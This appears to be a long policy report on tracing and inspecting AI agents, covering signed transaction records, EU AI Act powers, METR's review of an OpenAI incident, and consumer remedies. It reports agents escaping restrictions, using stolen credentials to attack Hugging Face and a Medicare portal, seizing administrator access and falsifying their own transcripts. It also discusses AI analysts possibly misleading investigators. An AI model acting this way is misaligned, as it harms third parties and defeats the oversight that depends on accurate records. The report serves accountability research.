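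Suppose the shopper from the earlier example allows the assistant app to spend up to $120 on one pair of shoes. One $118 pair arrives, but the card statement shows a charge of $236. The order went from the assistant company to the retailer and then to the payments firm. To find out who doubled the charge, an investigator needs a signed record from each.

| Firm | What its signed record must contain | What is lost without it |
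|---|---|---|
| Assistant company | A reference to the shopper's instruction, the limits of one pair and $120, an expiry time, and the identifiers of its agent and the retailer's | Proof of what the shopper allowed |
| Retailer | A fingerprint of the assistant company's record, the amount it asked the payments firm to charge, the time, and the identifiers of its agent and the payments firm's | Proof of which firm doubled the charge |
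| Payments firm | A fingerprint of the retailer's record, the amount charged, the time and a transaction number | The link between the card statement and the order |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the previous record. If anyone changes that record, the code no longer matches. The signature lets others check which firm produced a record, so the firm can't easily disown it later.

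The investigator starts with the transaction number and works backwards. If the retailer's record shows a request for $236, the mistake happened at the retailer, and if it shows a request for $118, the mistake happened at the payments firm. In either case, the assistant company's record shows that the shopper never allowed more than $120.

Without the retailer's record, the investigator has only an order for one pair and a charge of $236. The retailer can insist it asked for $118, and the payments firm can insist it was told to charge $236. The investigator knows which three companies were involved but can't prove which one should return the money.

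The payments firm could prevent this by refusing to charge a card until it receives a signed request, and by keeping its own copy. That gives the retailer a commercial reason to produce the record. But the record could still be false. If the assistant company signed a statement that the shopper had allowed $250, the shopper would need a copy of the original instruction to prove otherwise.

### Standards and agent protocols

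Signed records are much easier to connect if all three firms use the same format. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose three parts are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity (ANSI, 2026). Comments on a concept paper about identity were due by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), which expects the resulting standards to influence what buyers require and what supervisors do.

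In August 2026, the work was far from finished. Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies needed to fill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also called standardising agent protocols a key challenge, and described the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

Two existing protocols cover parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data. Its 2025 specifications include optional authorisation based on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents, each of which publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do. In the 2025 versions, the card can also name the organisation behind the agent and carry a digital signature.

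These features help one party recognise another, but they don't by themselves pass on the shopper's $120 limit across three firms. Chan and colleagues explain that an OAuth token, the digital pass a service issues after login, works only for that service. It can't link an agent's activity at different companies, or a helper to the agent that created it.

It would be better to settle how to trace an agent's actions to someone answerable before the protocols become hard to change. Chan and colleagues cite the system that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim to have a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. There is a version that can verify such claims, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

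### When many companies share the responsibility

Even a complete trail may lead to several companies that each contributed to the harm but couldn't see all of it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. In the case of the overloaded shop, the model's developer knows how the model tends to behave, but not that a software firm will give it a tool that can request pages without limit. The software firm knows about the tool, but not which websites the operator will choose. The operator chose the shoe shop, but may not know why the model keeps retrying.

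The EU's AI Act divides duties among these three roles and relies on companies to pass information down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this will be enough for agents, because the information may arrive too late or lack the necessary detail. Companies further down the chain also need technical means to monitor or override an agent, which a document from the developer doesn't provide.

An amendment adopted in 2026 helps in one situation, where a company changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk under the Act. That company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate by sharing technical documents and known failures and by giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

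The maker of the page-requesting tool may have no comparable duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies making tools for agents often count as neither model providers nor system providers. Under the Act, these companies' duties depend mainly on contracts, for which the EU's AI Office may write voluntary model terms. A shop that is harmed is not a party to those contracts.

For networks that span several companies, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting by pooling the information authorities already collect under the Act, perhaps in the AI Office. This would help a regulator identify which companies to contact, but it would be less useful for reconstructing what happened on Saturday, since most of the Act's reporting takes place before a product reaches the market. And if pricing agents have pushed up a price together, a regulator with perfect records might still not find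 a company at fault.

### Objections to registration

**Privacy.** An identifier that lets an investigator link an agent's spam across websites could also let an advertiser link a person's searches across them. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking cookies. They also worry that hackers could steal the database that links IDs to users, or that a government could demand it. In their 2025 paper, they add that losing anonymity, or fearing its loss, could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people.

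One reply is to have a trusted intermediary hold the names. The agent would show only that a real person was responsible for it, and the intermediary would release the name when the law required. This would keep the shopper's name from the shop, but it would also make the intermediary an attractive target. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and when.

Requiring IDs only for actions such as large payments or phone calls to strangers would expose fewer people. For ordinary shoe purchases, a new number each time should be enough, because the three firms' records already link the payments to the orders.

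Planted signals need no register, since they use the operator's existing account with a model company. They also intrude on privacy. Under the proposal by Chocron and colleagues, the company would accept only authorised requests and record them for audit, but would not tell the operator about the search, so someone wrongly suspected might never find out.

**The burden on small developers.** A large company can hire people to handle registration, but someone who runs an agent at home may find that websites block it. Chan and colleagues suggest automating registration, as the free service Let's Encrypt did for the certificates that secure websites. That could make registering cheap. Small developers would still struggle if the largest platforms recognised only their own IDs, so the rules would need to make platforms accept each other's.

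It makes more sense to base the duty on what an agent does than to exempt small developers. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI already concentrate on large developers, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this approach may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. An agent that moves large sums of money can cause serious harm even if it comes from a two-person firm, while a hobbyist's agent that sorts recipes probably can't.

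**Bad actors won't register.** They can also borrow or steal an ID, or have a registered agent buy something and pass it on. Services could refuse high-risk requests from agents without IDs. A telephone company, for example, could require an ID before letting an agent make calls. Requiring IDs is harder on ordinary websites, where an agent can pose as a person and may pass the tests meant to stop it.

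Some criminals do leave a trail because they want the best models, which usually run on a company's servers. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. Each use of the model went through a company that could link it to an account, even if the account holder gave a false name.

Registration would also cover the many operators who mean no harm. OpenAI would presumably have registered the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but it's less clear that the victims would have received the agents' IDs. The agents at Hugging Face had escaped their restrictions and used stolen credentials, so an ID attached to their permitted traffic could easily have been missing from the attack.

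An agent that runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account with a model company, and investigators can't use planted signals to trace it. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and agents that deal with it, though they concede that reports about an anonymous agent may give investigators little useful information.

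## Inspecting agents: official powers, outside auditors and the limits of records

Once investigators know which company ran an agent, they still need to see what the agent did, and the company holds most of the records. It can refuse to show them to a journalist or a customer. A shopper may be entitled to their own personal data, but that is much less than the agent's instructions and its messages to other agents. Officials in the European Union have stronger powers, the most important of which took effect on 2 August 2026.

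Before then, the European Commission could examine an advanced model only if its developer agreed. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still had no access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it.

### What the Commission may demand

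The Commission's new powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission ask a model's developer for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is incomplete or misleading. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

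If the documents are not enough, the AI Office, which supervises AI for the Commission, can test the model itself. *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, allows such tests to check compliance or to investigate whether one of the most capable models poses a risk to the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the testers ask for the model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and access to the computers that host it. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access may match that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the tests, since a company that could read the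 test questions might adjust its model to pass.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

These powers are strong, but an agent combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions that often come from another company. Testing the model behind the pricing agent would show how the model tends to behave, but not that the pricing firm had told its agent never to undercut a particular rival.

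To see that instruction, officials need power over the agent as a whole system. On 27 July 2026, the AI Office gained this power over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office's remit also covers AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include law enforcement and some financial uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new provision, which gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products are safe and legal. The Office can inspect these systems remotely or on the company's premises and, according to Mondaq, interview people during an inspection.

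National authorities supervise most other systems. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, gives them full access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data used to train and test them. High-risk systems include some used in education and the courts. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets but delay access. The code would show which tools the software offers an agent, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from the model's weights.

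The larger gap is that many agents are not high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that the high-risk category depends mainly on a system's purpose. An assistant that buys shoes probably falls outside it. The requirements for high-risk systems also won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The first information requests

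The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

Mondaq describes the content of the requests in more detail, although the date it gives, 29 August, cannot be right for all of them. It says one set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. On this account, those companies were asked about copyright and transparency, so the figure of 30 doesn't show how many companies had to explain how they control their agents.

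Nemko Digital, a certification company, writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* that the Commission's safety requests cover what access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The requests also cover how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

The Commission did not at first name the recipients. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that the requests did not themselves establish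 a breach.

The Commission was also still preparing to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the environments are ready, the Commission may have to use computers belonging to outside experts or to the companies it is inspecting.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

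Some American states have turned to audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Neither California bill was in force in 2026.

An annual audit is useful for checking things that change slowly, such as whether on-call staff have the authority to stop a test. It is much less useful for catching agents like those at OpenAI, which set up their main message board on 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. An auditor arriving the following January could only study whatever records were left.

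In September 2026, Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could ask about a strange alert on the day it appeared. That might have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found an earlier message board and let the test continue. But the companies could still limit what the evaluators see or publish, and a regulator can't fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary pledge.

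| Power or arrangement | Who inspects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | In force |
| AI Act, Article 75a | The AI Office, for the systems it supervises | In force |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | In force, but the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors, once a year | Future, from 2028 |
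| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state | Future, not in force |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a public register | Future, not in force |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the company admits | Voluntary |

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outsider can learn with a company's permission. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of computing time on its models to analyse the records.

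OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards, which agents had used during training in May, and the agents' takeover of further OpenAI systems after 13 July. OpenAI explained that an agent first gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. That period is sensible for a study of the attack but too narrow for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents.

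The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they worked together or concealed what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded several matters that a regulator would probably want to examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
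- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

The investigators' access improved over the three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300.

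To check whether important agents were missing from their transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of what those agents had done there.

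They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say they identified in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

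The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that they were wary of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions.

The day before the first visit, METR published a proposal setting out what a thorough investigation would need, which was far more than OpenAI provided. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

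| What METR recommends | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
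| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on site |

Critics objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Some argued that a report isn't independent if the company it concerns can remove parts of it. They also pointed out that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. One proposed remedy was a law giving investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

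The objection to the word "independent" is fair, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had identified, and it let them publish unflattering findings. The published terms also help readers judge the result. The report is good evidence of how the agents carried out the attack, but it can't establish why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do this, or whether the company has fixed the problem.

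The Commission would not need an invitation, and could choose its own dates and questions. It is less clear whether the Commission could inspect the main model. OpenAI said this was a research model it did not intend for production, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. The Commission may therefore take a broader view, which a developer could challenge in court.

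### Too little in public and too much in the logs

Most outsiders have to rely on what agent developers choose to publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. It found that most of their developers share little information about safety and evaluations.

A retailer choosing between two agents therefore can't tell whether one is safer or its developer has published more. If a developer never disclosed how often its agent exceeded a spending limit in tests, an inspector can't easily tell whether overspending in a shop is a new fault or one the developer knew about. A regulator can demand the missing results, as the Commission can from model developers under Article 91. A duty to publish them would also help retailers, but someone would have to enforce it, as the 30 or so companies with no training-data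 summary show.

An inspector who does get the records may have too much to read. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were several million tokens long. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

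The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

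An inspector could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and reading the passages on which they disagree. The inspector would need enough computing capacity to do this. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. When the Commission tests a model, it doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill, because its July regulation lets it specify how fast the model must respond and how much text it must process.

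Random sampling also helps, but only to detect common behaviour. Suppose a company ran 30,000 agents and an inspector read the transcripts of 300, chosen at random, and found no misconduct. The inspector could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agents had misbehaved. But that could still leave nearly 300 that had, and a single agent organised much of the work on OpenAI's message board, so a clean sample can't rule out serious misconduct.

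### Records split between firms and authorities

In a network that spans several companies, even full access to one of them may not reveal which company caused the harm. With the $236 card charge, for example, nobody could tell who was at fault without the retailer's record.

The companies may also answer to different authorities. If the assistant company developed its own model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant. If the retailer's agent runs on somebody else's model, a national authority would normally supervise that agent. The pricing firm may be in another country. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division makes it harder to decide who is responsible for an agent and could delay intervention.

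The AI Act offers some help. In the pre-2026-amendment version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a national authority that could not get information about a general-purpose model could ask the AI Office for it. The Office then had up to 30 days to supply what it considered relevant. That is fairly quick for two public bodies but slow compared with a pricing agent that updates every hour, which would set 720 prices in that time. The procedure also covered only investigations of high-risk systems.

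The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify what information and technical access the suppliers will give the provider. This could help the provider find out why a supplier's tool failed, but the requirement doesn't apply to companies whose agents merely trade with each other, such as the assistant company and the retailer.

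None of these routes works if a company has already deleted its records. Once the relevant rules apply, the AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI found after almost eight weeks, but it may be too short for an annual audit. If an agent misbehaves in March and the auditor arrives the following January, a company that keeps logs for six months will no longer have those from March.

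A better rule would require companies to keep logs at least until the audit that covers them has ended, and to stop deleting relevant records once they learn of an incident. Keeping records longer costs money and leaves more private information to protect, so it makes sense to set stricter requirements for agents that make payments or enter other people's systems than for agents that sort recipes.

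### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose. Competitors may benefit from learning how a developer trained a model, and would benefit more from a copy of the weights. Access also creates a security risk. When OpenAI offered its cyber model to the Commission in May, journalists asked how the model would be kept from people who might misuse it, and a spokesman gave no specifics.

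OpenAI's redactions stop readers from checking some of the evidence, but they didn't stop METR's investigators from seeing it. If the company can also withhold material from the investigators, they can't rule out that the missing material would change their conclusion.

EU law tries to avoid this by giving inspectors broad access and restricting what they can do with it. Experts the Commission appoints must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security. A company that faces a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. The July regulation generally reserves unredacted copies for named lawyers and experts from outside the company, and the Commission can have them read the documents on its premises.

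This would matter in a case about pricing agents. If several retailers had drifted towards the same high price, the Commission's file might contain each retailer's instructions to its agent. Showing those instructions to the other retailers could help them keep prices high. Outside lawyers and economists could challenge the Commission's analysis without passing the instructions to the people who set prices.

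Privacy needs further protection because an agent's logs contain people's private information. The shopping assistant's records would include the shopper's address and perhaps an earlier question about a medical treatment. An inspector investigating a card charge doesn't need to see that question. The company could supply only the messages about the purchase and replace the shopper's name with a number. It would have to use the same number throughout so that the inspector could still match the order to the payment.

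Someone who bought the shoes by hand at the inflated price would still see none of this. Outsiders could at least judge whether the inspection was thorough if they had a short public account of what the inspector examined, what the company withheld and how certain the findings are.

### Records that may be false

Even when inspectors can obtain and read a complete transcript, it can be wrong. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that a small share of the agents had falsified parts of their records. The cases they noticed were small and obvious tests. They thought extensive undetected tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

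If an agent could have altered its transcript, a clean transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. The best remedy is to keep a separate log on a system the agent can't access. Agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to some internal systems, so a company should probably also send a copy to another organisation.

An inspector could also compare the agents' transcripts with records kept by the systems they acted on. Hugging Face's own analysis, for example, counted about 17,600 automated actions during the attack, according to The Decoder. An action in Hugging Face's log that is missing from the transcripts would point to a gap or a false entry. This check only works for actions that reach somebody else's system, and only if the clocks and identifiers in the two sets of records can be matched.

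Even an accurate record of an agent's chain of thought may be a poor guide to what drove its action. Researchers have found that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that affected their answers. This reasoning is still useful to an inspector, particularly when an agent writes that it is breaking a rule, but the absence of a bad motive from the text doesn't show that the agent's conduct had an innocent cause.

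Suppose the assistant company has told its agent to favour a retailer that pays for referrals. The agent buys the $118 shoes and writes that it chose them for their fast delivery. An inspector could test this explanation by running the purchase 100 times with the referral instruction and 100 times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the agent buys the $118 pair 90 times with the instruction and 10 times without it, the instruction is driving the choice, even if the agent writes that delivery was the reason.

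To run that test, the inspector needs the agent's instructions, the prices it saw and the exact version of the model. Text logs are not enough, because developers replace and withdraw models. OpenAI had a good security reason to lock away the main model after the Hugging Face attack, but doing so also prevented METR's investigators from testing what had made its agents join in. If developers had to keep such a model in encrypted storage and let inspectors run it in a secure facility, inspectors could do these tests without putting the model back into use.

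## What consumers can stop, undo or challenge

Inspectors may need months to work out why an agent bought the wrong shoes. A user who wants a refund sooner can act quickly through their account with the assistant company or the bank that handles the payment. Someone harmed by another party's agent usually has neither option and must rely on legal rights, most of which apply to one decision at a time.

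### Undoing a $118 purchase

Suppose the shopper asked the assistant app only to compare running shoes. On Friday evening, the phone shows that the app has bought a pair for $118 and is now choosing a $60 jacket.

Pressing stop should prevent the jacket order, but it won't cancel the shoe order, because the retailer already has it and has no reason to think the shopper objects. It may also fail to stop work that the app has passed to other agents. *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the entrepreneur Faisal Hoque, who thinks a kill switch can work for a particular application but not for an entire connected network.

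The shopper should then withdraw the app's permission to buy, remove the saved card, and revoke the app's access at each connected service, such as the retailer, the email provider and the payment wallet. Many services list connected apps in their security settings. If the shopper typed a password into the app, they need to change it and log out all other devices. Even then, some credentials may keep working for a while.

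| Step | Further harm it can stop | Effect on the $118 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The jacket order | None |
| Withdraw the app's permissions | Later purchases through the app | None |
| Revoke access at each service | The app's use of those accounts | None |
| Return the shoes | None | Binds the retailer if the law or its own policy allows returns |
| Dispute the card payment | None | The bank may return the money, but the retailer can contest this |
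| Save the evidence | None | Supports a return, a dispute or a court claim |
| Complain to an authority | Perhaps similar purchases by other people's apps | Usually none |

Shoppers in the European Union have the simplest way to undo a purchase made by an AI agent. The Consumer Rights Directive lets them cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the shopper or the agent placed the order. The retailer must refund the price, though it can wait until the shopper sends the goods back, and the shopper may have to pay the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a cancellation button. Exceptions to the right to cancel include hotel rooms and concert tickets for a fixed date.

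Shoppers in the United States have no general right to return an online purchase, so they depend on the store's policy or their bank. Federal law gives credit card holders 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to dispute it in writing. They can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, so refusing the parcel helps. They can also claim that the use of the card was unauthorised, but this is harder because the claim fails if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A shopper who saved a card in a shopping app may have given the app apparent authority.

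Debit cards raise a similar problem, because if a customer gives somebody their card, the bank can treat that person's payments as authorised until the customer tells it the permission has ended. These rules were written about people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. A shopper whose app has gone wrong should therefore tell the bank straight away, as well as change the app's settings. Even if the shopper wins a dispute, the retailer can still argue in court that the shopper owes it $118.

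The best evidence is the original instruction, because it shows that the shopper asked only for a comparison. The shopper should save the instruction, the app's messages and the order confirmation before closing any account. A small claims court can then use them to decide who pays. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both enforce consumer law, but neither settles individual disputes. They use complaints mainly to spot patterns and choose cases.

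### Settings that may not work as users expect

All of this assumes that the settings do what they appear to do. Two Californians dispute this in a lawsuit about Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that they filed the case on 27 November 2026. They claim that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and had not opened the assistant. These addresses can contain search terms. One plaintiff had used the browser for banking and to research medical conditions, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

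No court has ruled on the claims, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November. The case still illustrates a practical difficulty for users, who can see that a switch is off but not what the software sends. An independent technician could check the browser's traffic, but few users could.

If the claims are true, a group action could give users a remedy that the switch did not. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the transfers and order Perplexity to delete the data. In September 2025, a jury told Google to pay $425.7 million for collecting data from millions of users who had switched off a tracking feature. CNA reports that the collection went on for eight years and that Google has appealed.

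### The user's right of control in agency law

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, seems a natural source of stronger rights for users. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the person who gives the instructions, called the principal, can check the agent's work throughout the relationship, give new instructions and end the agent's authority. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty. If a personal shopper secretly took a referral fee and stopped searching at a price of $118, the customer could sue for the money.

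But ending an agent's authority doesn't undo an earlier bargain the agent had authority to make. Agency law also protects sellers, because otherwise principals could keep good deals and disown bad ones. Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 pm to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 am. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The manager didn't mention a price, but the assistant could reasonably believe the instruction covered the courier, so the manager has to pay.

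A shopper who tells an app to "sort out shoes for Sunday's race" has probably authorised a purchase, while one who asks for a comparison has not. Even then, the retailer may have a case if the shopper's conduct gave it good reason to think the app was allowed to buy, such as leaving the app logged in with a saved card.

Unlike a human agent, an AI agent can't be made to bear a loss. A human agent agrees to take the job and knows that if they exceed their authority, they could lose their pay or be liable for the deal. Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent and doesn't fear penalties. It also has no money, so the loss falls on the shopper, the retailer or the assistant company, whose terms of service will probably disclaim perfect performance. To claim disloyalty, a shopper has to show that the company owed them a duty, because the app can't owe one.

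Companies can't avoid liability by treating their software as a separate agent. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. The decision helps people who deal with a company's agent, but a retailer could use similar reasoning against a shopper who blames their own app for a purchase.

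The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, makes this easier for the retailer. It allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what the software did. A person who makes a mistake when dealing with a company's software can sometimes undo it if the software gave them no chance to correct it. The Act doesn't clearly cover a mistake made by the person's own software.

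Desai and Riedl would use agency law mainly as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a human buyer can ignore a $120 limit, but a payment system can reject an AI agent's request to spend more. They also want developers to train agents to avoid conflicts of interest and explain their actions, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. This would help the shopper more than a right to sue over $118, but the company behind the assistant would have to train it to turn down deals that the company may profit from.

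The argument that an agent can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation is less convincing. It is true of an agent that uses a channel the seller has built for other software, but Comet's assistant used Amazon's website through the customer's browser, and Amazon went to court to stop it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It alleged that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser violated Amazon's terms of service by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent. The customers had asked the assistant to shop for them. The courts had to decide whether the customers' permission was enough to let the assistant use their accounts when Amazon objected.

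On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California found that it probably was not and barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

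Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant was a tool, however advanced. The court then had to decide which person had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers.

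Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for using the website. The customer's browser then contacted Amazon. Since Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed the website. Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking law was likely to fail for the same reason.

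Amazon also argued that the ban protected it from harm, partly because the assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer. The court considered this evidence weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that the ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The ruling was still in place on 10 September.

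The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary ban, so the court assessed only which side was likely to win. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly, or for one over which the developer has more control. Cooley adds that the court left open other claims, including breach of contract.

Amazon soon turned to contract law. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told customers who sent Muse to the store that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against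 Perplexity on 21 September, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

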